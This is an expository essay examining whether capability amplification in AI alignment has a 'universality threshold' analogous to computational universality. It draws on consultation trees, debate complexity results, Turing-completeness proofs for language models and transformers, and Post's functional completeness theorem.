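# The analogy between universality thresholds in capability amplification and computational universality

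## The argument and the two ideas it joins

Capability amplification builds a strong problem-solver from a weak one by calling the weak one many times and combining its answers into something no single call would have produced. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend. Computational universality, an older idea from mathematics, is a machine's ability to imitate any other computing machine when given a suitable program.

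The argument compares weak problem-solvers to the parts of a universal machine. Such a machine consists of a few very simple parts, yet with the right program and enough time and memory it can carry out any computation. Weak problem-solvers might be similar. Once they are good enough to follow a general procedure, a large enough arrangement of them could reach any capability, and improving each one would save time but add no new capabilities. The universality threshold is the level of quality at which this happens, if there is one. It matters for alignment because a weak system is easier to check than a strong one. If the threshold exists and is low, designers can start with a component they have examined thoroughly and reach greater capabilities by using more copies of it.

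### Amplification, distillation and the consultation tree

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the method in *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019), an essay he first posted in October 2016. He argues that an AI system that only imitates people cannot improve on them, but that stating precisely what people want from a powerful system would be a massive project in itself. So he leaves "good" undefined and looks for a transformation that turns any policy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs, into a better one.

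In Christiano's example, a question-answering system, A, answers "I don't know" when asked directly whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds to spare then asks A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that it is done by measuring how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets the answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano uses A⁺ to refer to the whole process, including the person, which has answered a question that A alone could not.

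A supplied a definition and two facts. The person saw which questions would help, put them in order and did the division at the end. The component is the bounded person or model that answers one question at a time, and a consultation is one call to it. In this example, A was the component and did none of the planning.

The general problem has the same structure but larger numbers. Christiano supposes that A runs in one second and that the process implementing A⁺ has a day. The process may run any number of copies of A, copy them partway through a task, and use human thought or other tools. It does not need to be efficient. He counts one policy as at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, each no better than the amplification of the one before it.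 Ideally, every policy that designers can efficiently implement would be reachable from the trivial policy, which always outputs nothing.

A chain needs more than one round, and the number of consultations multiplies with each one. If each round consults the system from the round before a hundred times, five rounds consult the original component ten billion times. Distillation avoids this growth by training a fast model after each round to imitate the slow amplified system, and that model becomes the component for the next round. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Alex Zhu wrote after many conversations with Christiano, compares the cycle to taking two steps forward and one step back, because the new model should be stronger than the old component but much weaker than the amplified system that trained it. Zhu adds that imitation mostly gets the new model started, and that most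 of the assurance that it is safe has to come from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system helps to set the rewards and inspects the model's reasoning.

Christiano works out what amplification would produce with unlimited resources by expanding each round into calls to H, a person together with any tools other than A. Amplifying the trivial policy gives a simple computation that calls H. Amplifying again gives a computation that calls H and the result of the first round, which is itself made of calls to H, so the whole computation reduces to calls to H. The same holds for every later round. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which he calls Ω. Ω has a short description, but no computer could evaluate it. It is useful as a limit because no number of rounds can achieve anything that Ω cannot.

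Ω is very similar to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a structure from the alignment literature that can more plainly be called a consultation tree. In it, a person can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can in turn ask copies of their own. Zhu pictures an infinite tree of humans in boxes who break questions down, pass the pieces on and get answers back instantly. He distinguishes a weak form, in which the people can only ask and answer questions, from a strong form, in which they can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory. The tree is idealised in other ways too. Zhu warns that the boxes should hold a trained assistant rather than a human, and that no system produced along the way thinks like the tree.

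### Turing machines and universal machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 to define exactly what it means to compute something by following rules. The machine has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, with one symbol or a blank in each square. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a finite table determines everything it does. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives either an instruction to halt or the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one square, and the next state.

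Three rows of such a table are enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry", and each row covers one symbol it can read. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, then halts with 1100 (twelve).

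That machine can only add one. But Turing showed that a single fixed table can do the work of all the others. The tape of this universal machine holds a coded copy of another machine's table, along with that machine's current state and the contents of its tape. The universal machine finds the row that applies, makes the change it specifies, records the new state and repeats. Its own table never changes and need not be large, because everything specific to the job is on the tape. The analogy is appealing because a machine with such simple parts can compute anything that is computable.

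The forum essay *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An abstract machine is Turing-universal if, for any Turing machine, some string of bits makes it imitate that machine exactly from then on. Anything, including a notation, a video game or a whole family of machines, is Turing-complete if one can use it to simulate every computable function. This terminology is not entirely standard, as the essay's author notes. Turing-universality belongs to a single device that takes instructions, while Turing-completeness leaves open how much work goes into setting up the simulation and reading off the result. To show how this can mislead, the essay uses the example of an infinite string of digits such as those of π. Someone could search the digits for the answer to any question and might conclude that the string is Turing-complete, even though the searcher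 did all the computing.

The same confusion can arise with consultations. Showing that every task can be performed by some arrangement of consultations is weaker than showing that a single arrangement can perform whatever task its instructions describe. The weaker result allows a designer to build a new arrangement for each task, and the ability that the component appears to have may then come from the designer.

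### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The component can reliably carry out one step of a general procedure, meaning a fixed set of rules that handles a whole range of tasks when it receives different programs or data.
2. Steps compose without limit: there can always be another consultation, and there is always somewhere to store its result.
3. Every capability of interest is the output of some procedure.
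4. The composite can find that procedure, or someone can give it the procedure.

If all four premises hold, any component that satisfies the first is enough to build a composite that can reach every capability of interest.

The first two premises only describe a machine, whose parts need little skill. A clerk who can read a symbol, look up a row and write another symbol could do the work, provided the clerk makes no mistakes. The premise about capabilities, by contrast, relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which mathematicians generally accept and which holds that Turing machines can compute whatever any step-by-step method can compute. The premise assumes that proving a theorem, writing a good textbook or judging a political plan comes down to such a method. Many people who work on AI would grant that, but this would only mean that a method exists, not that anyone can write it down.

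The argument therefore needs a separate premise, that the method can be found. This premise is easy to overlook because computability theory takes the program on the tape as given. Without it, the argument shows that some arrangement of consultations would write the textbook, but not how to tell that arrangement from the countless others that would write nonsense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of Christiano's proposal, directed his objection at this premise.

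### Who makes the comparison, and in what words

Zhu comes closest to the argument above. He writes that difficult and creative insights all come from chains of smaller and easier ones, and that the first assistant should be able to arrive at arbitrarily complex things if it is a "universal reasoner" and reflects for long enough. He defines a universal reasoner as one that can implement arbitrary Turing machines by reflecting. The chains of insights correspond to the claim that every capability has a procedure behind it, and the universal reasoner is the component that can carry out the steps. Zhu does not say how the reasoner finds the right chain, though he seems to expect it to do so by reflecting.

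For readers who find this hard to believe, he offers some arithmetic. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ from there to 120 makes the work take 100 times as long. A person with an IQ of 120 could then find the proof in 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't involve Turing machines, and each step assumes that extra time can make up for missing ability, which someone who doubts that the threshold exists would deny. If the proof requires an idea that the person at 120 would never grasp, that person would not find it even in two billion years.

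Zhu also reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are not universal reasoners but that most humans past some threshold of intelligence are. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. So his endorsement is only weak evidence that he would defend the sentence about Turing machines as written.

Christiano's own essays use the word "universal" in several senses. *Capability amplification* ends with a series of schemes, and he calls the most elaborate one "universal". Its agents share a large external memory, and any of them can run a program on that memory and see the result. The scheme therefore includes an ordinary computer, and it would be computationally universal however badly its agents reasoned, as long as somebody wrote the programs. Calling the scheme "universal" therefore does not by itself imply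 that its agents must meet any particular standard.

Christiano (2018) uses the word differently in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay on whether advanced AI will arrive by sudden breakthrough or gradual acceleration. There it describes an AI that, given enough time, would learn on its own and reach arbitrarily high levels of capability. He thought that researchers could already build such systems if they tried, but that the systems would be very slow.

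His most careful treatment asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but lie beyond human understanding. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, treats this as an open question on which amplification seems to depend. He then defines "ascription universality". For every computation C there must be a version of the question-answering system, A[C], that is better informed than C, whatever beliefs one might reasonably read into C's behaviour. "Better informed" has a technical sense. Write 𝔼 for the expectations of whoever is judging, 𝔼¹ for those of A[C] and 𝔼² for those read into C. Then, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

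𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In plain terms, a judge who learns both estimates goes with the one from A[C].

This requires more than the ability to run C. Christiano considers a computation that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. A team of clerks could reproduce the simulation perfectly and finish with only a list of atomic positions. To match any beliefs about Alice and Bob that one could ascribe to the computation, the team would also have to work out how the atoms relate to the people. Christiano mentions the universal Turing machine to compare overhead. He would like A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal machine runs any other machine with a modest slowdown. He does not claim, in either of the essays that set out amplification and ascription universality, that being able to imitate a Turing machine is enough.

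The most direct statement of the analogy predates all of these and does not concern amplification. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether some level of capability in a learning machine is "analogous to universality in a formal model of computation", meaning a level at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguishes this level from human-level intelligence and from speed. If humans built an AI as intelligent as themselves, it would not follow that either they or the AI could keep improving forever, and a faster machine cannot necessarily learn more. After weighing arguments on both sides, Hall concludes that the level exists. However, his learner changes as it improves, whereas the component in a round of amplification stays the same, so any gain has to come from how its answers are combined.

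### Qualities along which a threshold could lie

Components differ in several respects at once, which the phrase "good enough" obscures. These include the time available for each consultation, which may be a second or a day, and the size of the input. Christiano imagines restricting a human to a set of inputs small enough that the person behaves reasonably on all of them, but rich enough to be universal. He concedes that this would exclude any know-how the person can use only when looking at something large.

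Prior knowledge also matters. Christiano asks how copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each lasting one day, could together write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any one copy to learn the theory, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many copies. He calls this a hard problem. Accuracy, the share of consultations that return a correct answer, matters too, and Zhu uses 80% as an illustration. The last quality is skill at dividing problems, which the person in the solubility example had and the component did not need. Even capable people are better at dividing some problems than others. Zhu gives translation as an example of a task that is hard to break into parts, because people who do it well have little explicit knowledge of how they do it.

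A single step of a Turing machine requires very little of this. A person can perform it in a few seconds by looking at one symbol and one row of a table. They need to be very accurate, but they don't need to know any physics or what the computation is for. If carrying out steps were all that mattered, the threshold would be far below the level of the people in Zhu's arithmetic. Anyone who places it within the human range, as Zhu reports that Christiano does, must require something more of the component, probably that it help find the procedure.

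It is also unclear whether components can be ranked from worse to better, as the word "threshold" suggests. Chris Leong, commenting on Christiano's essay, pointed out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. For example, a component that knows few facts but is good at dividing problems might, once amplified, overtake one that knows more but never divides a question, even if the second gives better answers on its own.

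## Building a universal computer out of bounded consultations

Two of the premises, that the component can carry out one step and that steps compose without limit, are the best supported part of the argument. A universal machine can be built out of consultations in several ways, none of which requires much of the component. They differ mainly in where they store memory.

### Christiano's four schemes

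In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano describes four ways to combine copies of a policy A, each extending the one before. In the first, preprocessing, an agent running A looks at an observation and writes a hint for "a copy of yourself" who will have to respond to it. A second agent running A, the leader, then sees both the observation and the hint and responds. The pair has twice as long to think as one copy would, and Christiano claims little more than that a hint should be better than nothing. This scheme can't be universal, because two bounded consultations are still bounded.

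In the second scheme, the leader decides what to ask. It can create new agents, copy existing ones and question any of them, many times over, before it acts. The number and content of the consultations now depend on earlier answers. But every answer still goes through the leader, so the scheme can't handle a job that is too large for the leader to keep track of.

The third scheme lets every agent create other agents and include pointers to agents in its messages, so that whoever receives a message can consult them. An agent can spread a large body of information over many others and pass on a pointer to the one at the root. Agents can also form a tape if they are arranged in a row, with each remembering one symbol and holding pointers to its left and right neighbours. Anyone with a pointer to one of these agents can move along the tape, and creating another agent at the end adds a square.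 The third scheme is therefore already computationally universal if its agents follow instructions without mistakes, although Christiano calls only the fourth scheme "universal".

The fourth scheme adds the shared external memory and the ability to run programs on it. The observation goes into the memory, and the leader learns only where it is. Messages can also point into the memory. In Christiano's example, the leader asks a subagent whether it can distinguish a stored array from random bytes, without either of them copying the array into a message. He later described "meta-execution", essentially a formal version of this scheme, as his best proposal at the time. The fourth scheme can't compute anything that the third can't, because a row of agents can store and process whatever a memory can. But it is faster, and it relieves the agents of mechanical work that an ordinary program does better.

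### Adding one in three consultations

The three-row machine that adds one to a binary number shows how little each consultant has to do. Suppose a new consultant handles each step. The consultant receives a slip with one symbol, the current state and the rule table, and replies with the symbol to write and what to do next. A bookkeeper holds the tape, makes the change and prepares the next slip. Adding one to 1011, starting at the last digit in the state "carry", takes three consultations.

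| Consultation | Tape before | Symbol on the slip | Reply | Tape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 1 (fourth digit) | write 0, move left, stay in "carry" | 1010 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1 (third digit) | write 0, move left, stay in "carry" | 1000 |
| 3 | 1000 | 0 (second digit) | write 1, halt | 1100 |

No consultant sees the whole number. A hundred-digit number would take at most 101 consultations, and the slips would be no longer than before. If the bookkeeper replaces the three rows with the table of a universal machine, the same office can run any program. One of the smallest universal machines has only 15 states and two symbols.

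The bookkeeper needs no intelligence either, only unlimited paper. All of the growth in the system happens on the tape.

### The same machine without a shared tape

The weak form of the consultation tree has no bookkeeper or tape, but the people in it can still run the machine by asking about its history, with questions of the form "What is in cell i at time t?" The answer gives the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state.

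The head moves at most one cell per step, so a cell's contents at time t depend only on that cell and its two neighbours at time t−1. An agent asked for those contents asks three copies of itself about the three cells at time t−1, applies the rule table and answers. At time 0, it reads the answer from the input.

We can number the cells of 1011 from 1 to 4, starting at the left, and ask what is in cell 2 at time 3. The three copies report that at time 2, cell 1 contains a 1, cell 2 contains a 0 with the head on it in state "carry", and cell 3 contains a 0. The rule for a 0 in "carry" is to write 1 and halt, so the answer is 1, which matches the second digit of 1100.

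Each copy asks three more, so three steps need 27 questions about time 0, and 20 steps need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Almost all of these are repeats, because only 41 different cells at time 0 can affect the answer. If copies could look up what others had already worked out, the entire 20-step calculation would take 441 questions. Without shared memory, no copy stores the tape, so copies work out the same parts of it repeatedly.

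The questions stay short, however. Writing the number of step one trillion takes only thirteen digits. A person who can read nothing longer than a sentence can therefore take part in a computation far too long for anyone to write down. This is the basis of the strongest result about weak trees.

### What a consultation tree can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. NP contains those whose "yes" answers a machine can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. EXP allows the number of steps to grow exponentially with a power of n, and R contains every problem that a Turing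 machine can decide. Each of these classes contains the ones before it. EXP is provably larger than P. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is also larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used these classes to study which problems a weak judge can settle with strong help. In their proposal, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their theoretical analysis, they replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge who hears no statements can settle problems in P. With one statement to use as evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP. Each further statement moves the judge up one level in a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of statements can grow polynomially with n, the judge can settle any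 problem in PSPACE.

Counting primes is one example. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. She also has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The debaters do all the counting, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

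The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also lets someone choose a suitable judge for each problem, so part of the program comes from outside the debate. The same halving method can check a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, but only if the simulation is deterministic. When each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, though Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

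The judge in a debate can do very little of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for inputs of length n, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all inputs of a given length. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20. The judge is therefore an extreme case of a bounded component. But the debaters find the answer, so debate is a weaker precedent for amplification than it may seem.

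Irving and colleagues connect debate and amplification through PSPACE. This class can be defined using games of polynomial length between opponents, which match debate, or equivalently using recursion to polynomial depth, which matches amplification.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger studies consultation trees directly. He assumes a human, H, who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder. The model, M, can be arbitrarily strong, and H can consult it during training. Hubinger asks which problems M would answer correctly if training succeeded perfectly. For amplification, perfect training means that M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, so the model always gives the answer the human would give with the model's help.

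In his first proof, each question contains the machine's state and its entire tape. The human carries out one step and asks the model what happens from there. The human can only read questions of polynomial length, so the tape must fit within that limit, and the weak tree reaches PSPACE. A reader then sketched the cell-by-cell construction in the comments, and Hubinger published a full proof along the same lines in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). His version measures positions from the head. To find out what happens at step i, the human asks three questions about step i−1: one for the state and the symbol under the head, one for the symbol to the left of the head, and one for the symbol to its right. The top question is about a step so late that the machine must have halted by then. Each question contains at most a few symbols and two numbers, so the tape can be exponentially long, and the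 weak tree reaches EXP.

This is consistent with the PSPACE figure from Irving and colleagues because they count recursion of polynomial depth, whereas a question about step i is i levels above the bottom of the tree, and i can be exponentially large. Hubinger claims only lower bounds, but a simple count suggests that a weak tree can't go further. There are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length, so if no question leads back to itself, an exponential-time machine could answer them all one after another and reuse the answers.

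Pointers remove the limit. In the strong form of the tree, the human stores the tape as a linked list centred on the head and handles only the part next to the head. The tape can then be any length, and the tree can run any Turing machine known to halt. Hubinger concludes that the strong tree reaches R. His argument is the closest the alignment literature comes to a proof that amplification is computationally universal, and it uses the same device as the row of agents in Christiano's third scheme.

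It is unclear how well these results apply to people. One commenter pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, while humans have fixed limits. He could solve any logic puzzle of a certain NP-complete type with fewer than ten clauses, but he could not multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. He also found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because they have people simulate Turing machines, which nobody expects them to do in practice, whereas debaters are supposed to narrow down a disagreement. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as something like analogies for comparing proposals.

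Another commenter concluded that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P at scale, nobody can build the perfectly trained models that the proofs describe, and any argument that such models are safe would not carry over to real ones. Hubinger largely agreed, adding that designers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect training. The objection applies equally to the claims about capability. The equation M(q) = H(q, M) gives the human correct answers to the three questions about step i−1 without counting the computation needed to find them. In a real system, those answers would have to come from either an exponentially large tree or exponentially difficult training.

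The proofs also leave open whether trees of humans are "sufficiently universal" to solve the hard problems people want AI for, because even if a tree can run any program, someone still has to find the right one. Hubinger had raised this question shortly before in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), where he made the usefulness of amplification depend on the answer. If those problems require flashes of insight that a tree can't reproduce, he wrote, the approach wouldn't be competitive.

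### Language models as the component

All of these constructions assume a component that never makes a mistake. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a real language model as that component. Such a model reads a limited stretch of text, its context, and produces a continuation. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can't be universal by itself. Schuurmans therefore connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory. The combined system simulates U₁₅,₂, the universal machine with 15 states and two symbols.

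In each cycle, a small program takes the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol under the head. The prompt consists of some worked examples and one instruction. For state A, the instruction amounts to "if the symbol is 1, write 1, move right and go to A; otherwise, write 0, move right and go to B". The model has to output the correct result, which the program reads to update the memory and head position before fetching the next prompt. Schuurmans restricted the program's text handling to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so that nobody could say the program was doing the computing.

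The prompt contains the current symbol but not the head's position or the rest of the tape, so only a limited number of prompts can occur. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, and one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans tested all of them at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely output, and every result was correct. As long as the model keeps giving the same answers, the simulation is exact for any program and any input. Experiments on language models rarely support such a general claim, because they usually test only a sample of an unlimited set of possible inputs.

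The success was fragile, though. Schuurmans did not get the construction to work with every large model he considered, and the prompts took some effort. Conditionals were the hardest part. He got reliable results for "if–then" but not for "if–then–else", which also kept him from using a smaller universal machine that needs three conditionals per state. The threshold for this construction was therefore the ability to follow one conditional without fail, and one could not assume that a large model in 2023 had it.

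The model's part in the computation is also modest. A table with 30 entries could replace its 540 billion parameters, and the system would still be universal. The memory provides unlimited space, the loop provides repetition, and the table comes from U₁₅,₂, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. The experiment does show that the model can act as the table when prompted, without retraining.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, concede that the text-processing program in the earlier system did some of the computing. They remove it, along with the separate memory, by using a Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads a fixed number of symbols from the start of the string, finds the rule for that combination, adds the rule's output to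 the end and deletes the first symbol. Language models generate text in a similar way, except that a new token normally goes right after the text the model has just read. In the 2024 system, the new token goes to the end of the whole string, which can be much longer than the model's context.

Translated into a Lag system, U₁₅,₂ has 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols, and each rule reads only two symbols. With a single system prompt from Schuurmans and colleagues, gemini-1.5-pro-001, a later Google model, applied every rule correctly. In certain cases the model had to output two symbols instead of one, which allows the string to grow without limit and the system to be universal. If the model always output exactly one symbol, the string would never grow, and the system would be a linear bounded automaton, which has only as much memory as its input takes up. The universal system is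 extremely slow, since moving the head one cell to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes close to a million calls to the model. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, builds on this translation to give a procedure for demonstrating what a language model can simulate.

Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided". That is fair in that no other program interprets its output, but something still has to store the string, move the window along it and add each new symbol to the end. Their proof also assumes deterministic output, a string that can grow without limit, and a model that never misapplies a rule, however long it runs.

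A second line of work studies what a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, could compute if someone were free to choose its weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) brings the results together. Almost all known results place a transformer that must answer immediately within TC⁰, a limited class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If it can write down an unlimited number of intermediate steps and read them back, a practice known as chain of thought, it can simulate any Turing machine, using the written steps to record the machine's state and tape. This is the closest mathematical parallel to what amplification is meant to do, because a component with strict limits becomes capable of any computation through repetition alone. But it takes a lot of repetition. With fixed numerical precision and only about log n intermediate steps on an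 input of length n, one standard type of transformer stays within AC⁰, which doesn't even include deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

Precision was the most questionable assumption in the early proofs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares how much precision different constructions need. One from 2020 stores the machine's whole tape in the digits of numbers inside the network, so a tape of a million cells requires roughly a million bits of precision. Such a network is hardly a bounded component, since it contains the machine's memory. In the 2026 construction, the precision of the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps, that is some constant times a number between 4 and 5.

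Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, go further and keep both the precision and the number of parameters fixed. Only the context window has to grow, and it grows with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time. With a window of a given length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in the corresponding amount of memory. The proof compares the transformer to a Post machine, a close relative of the Lag system. As *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) notes, the drawback is that each step of the Turing machine takes at least as many reasoning steps, up to a constant factor, as there are cells in memory.

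A construction that needs new weights for each Turing machine shows only that transformers as a family are Turing-complete. Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt, which matters more for the analogy. The prompt corresponds to the program on a universal machine's tape. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a result of this kind as the first to establish Turing completeness "from the perspective of prompts". Qiu and colleagues' result is still an existence proof about a transformer with specially constructed weights.

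*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the most recent of these papers, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about transformers on their own. It finds that with finite precision and inputs of unlimited length, errors prevent a transformer from reproducing some Turing machines, including one for arithmetic. Even with infinite precision, a small change to the input affects the output less as the input gets longer. These results seem to conflict with Li and Wang's, probably because Li and Wang let the context window grow to suit each job, while the 2026 paper considers a single transformer that must handle inputs of any length. This comparison is uncertain because the two papers define their models differently. The 2026 paper also proves that random training has zero probability of producing a suitable transformer when its chain of thought is limited.

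The paper's positive result is about agents, in which transformers work with separate modules that make decisions, execute steps and store information. Such agents are Turing-complete even if the transformers have finite precision. The memory module serves as the bookkeeper's tape, and the transformers only have to handle inputs of limited size correctly.

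## What composition can never add

We can prove that consultations can produce something by building it from them, but proving that they can't is harder because nobody can try every arrangement. The usual method is to find a property that every part has and that composition preserves. If the target lacks that property, no arrangement of those parts will produce it, however large. Logic gates are the simplest example, and mathematicians know every way in which a set of gates can fail to be universal.

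### Why AND and OR never make NOT

A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and produces one output. AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 when at least one is, and NOT reverses its single input. AND and OR are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

Suppose one input to a circuit of AND and OR gates rises from 0 to 1. The output of each gate connected to that input either stays the same or rises. The same is then true of the next gates, and so on through the circuit, so the circuit's final output can't fall. This means the whole circuit is monotone. NOT isn't monotone, because its output falls when its input rises, so no circuit of AND and OR gates, however large, can act as NOT.

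NAND, which is AND with its output reversed, has no such limit. Connecting both of its inputs to the same wire gives NOT. Reversing its output gives AND, and reversing both of its inputs gives OR. With those three gates, a builder can produce any table of outputs by writing one AND term for each row that should give 1 and joining the terms with OR.

A set of gates that avoids one limiting property may still have another. NOT is not monotone, but combining it with XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, still can't produce AND. In any circuit made from NOT and XOR, flipping a given input either always changes the output or never does. In AND, flipping the first input changes the output only when the second is 1.

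### Post's five classes

The logician Emil Post announced a complete classification of such limits in 1920 and published it in 1941. A closed class is a set of functions from which composition can never lead out, such as the monotone functions. It is maximal if it leaves something out but adding any single function from outside would make everything available. For functions of 0s and 1s there are exactly five maximal closed classes:

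- functions that keep 1, meaning that they output 1 when every input is 1
- functions that keep 0, meaning that they output 0 when every input is 0
- monotone functions
- linear functions, in which each input either always affects the output or never does
- self-dual functions, in which reversing every input reverses the output

Post's theorem is that a set of gates can produce every function of 0s and 1s if and only if, for each of the five classes, the set contains a gate outside that class. Pelletier and Martin (1990) wrote a new proof in *Post's Functional Completeness Theorem* because few logicians knew the result and Post's notation made the original hard to follow. The table applies their definitions to some common gates.

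| Gate | Keeps 1 | Keeps 0 | Monotone | Linear | Self-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| NOT | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| XOR | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Constant 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| NAND | no | no | no | no | no |

A set of gates is not universal if some column has a "yes" for every gate in the set. For AND and XOR, the only column where both have a "yes" is the one for gates that output 0 when all their inputs are 0. Adding the constant 1, a gate that ignores its inputs, makes the set universal. The missing part can therefore be almost useless by itself.

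One half of the theorem follows from the argument about monotone circuits. Composition preserves each of the five properties, so if all the gates in a set belong to one class, every circuit built from them does too. For the other half, Pelletier and Martin show how to build every Boolean function from a set of gates that isn't contained in any of the five classes. They take a gate that doesn't keep 1 and connect all its inputs to one wire, which gives either NOT or the constant 0. A gate that doesn't keep 0 likewise gives either NOT or the constant 1. If neither gives NOT, both constants are available. A gate that isn't monotone has some setting at which raising one input lowers the output, and using the constants to hold the other inputs at that setting gives NOT.

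If NOT was obtained first, a gate that isn't self-dual supplies the constants. Such a gate gives the same output for some row of inputs and for that row with every bit flipped, so connecting p to the inputs that are 1 in that row and NOT p to the others produces a constant. Finally, a gate that isn't linear can be reduced to a two-input gate with an odd number of 1s in its table. There are eight of these, and each is AND, possibly with inputs or the output negated. AND and NOT are then enough to build every other gate.

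Universal machines have a limit too, because the functions that Turing machines can compute are a closed class. Suppose a program q could always determine whether a given program outputs "no" when run on its own text. When run on its own text, q would have to output "yes" exactly when it outputs "no", so q can't exist. Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues derive this kind of limit in a general setting in *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, where universality combined with a form of negation implies that some problems have no solution. They also prove a condition that anything universal must meet. It implies that no finite collection of spin systems, which physicists use to model many interacting parts, can simulate all the others.

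Even a perfect component would not let amplification compute every function. The argument for a universality threshold requires only the capabilities that some procedure can produce, so a limit on amplification matters to the argument when it falls below that level.

### Christiano's obstructions

Christiano defines limits on amplification in a similar way. He starts with a class 𝒜 of policies that designers can implement efficiently, such as those a ten-layer neural network can represent. A policy is reachable if a chain of amplifications leads to it and every policy in the chain belongs to 𝒜. An obstruction divides 𝒜 into a lower part, 𝓛, and an upper part, 𝓗, so that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never gives one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗.

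If any policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies reachable from the starting point, and let 𝓗 be the rest. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 can't match one in 𝓗, because the policy in 𝓗 would then be reachable. An obstruction can also be a score with a threshold that amplification can't cross. Christiano hoped that research would produce both a method that reaches many policies and an obstruction that proves no others are reachable.

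Some readers of Christiano's essay had trouble with its definitions. Rohin Shah noted that "at least as good" leaves some pairs of policies unranked, since each may do better in different situations, so he preferred to require that each amplified policy be at least as good as the next one in the chain. This is stronger than requiring the next one to be no better. Another commenter found the definition of an obstruction circular, because dividing the policies seems to require already knowing what good behaviour is. He suggested amplifying until nothing improves and calling whatever remains out of reach 𝓗. This removes the circularity but gives little information about what 𝓗 contains.

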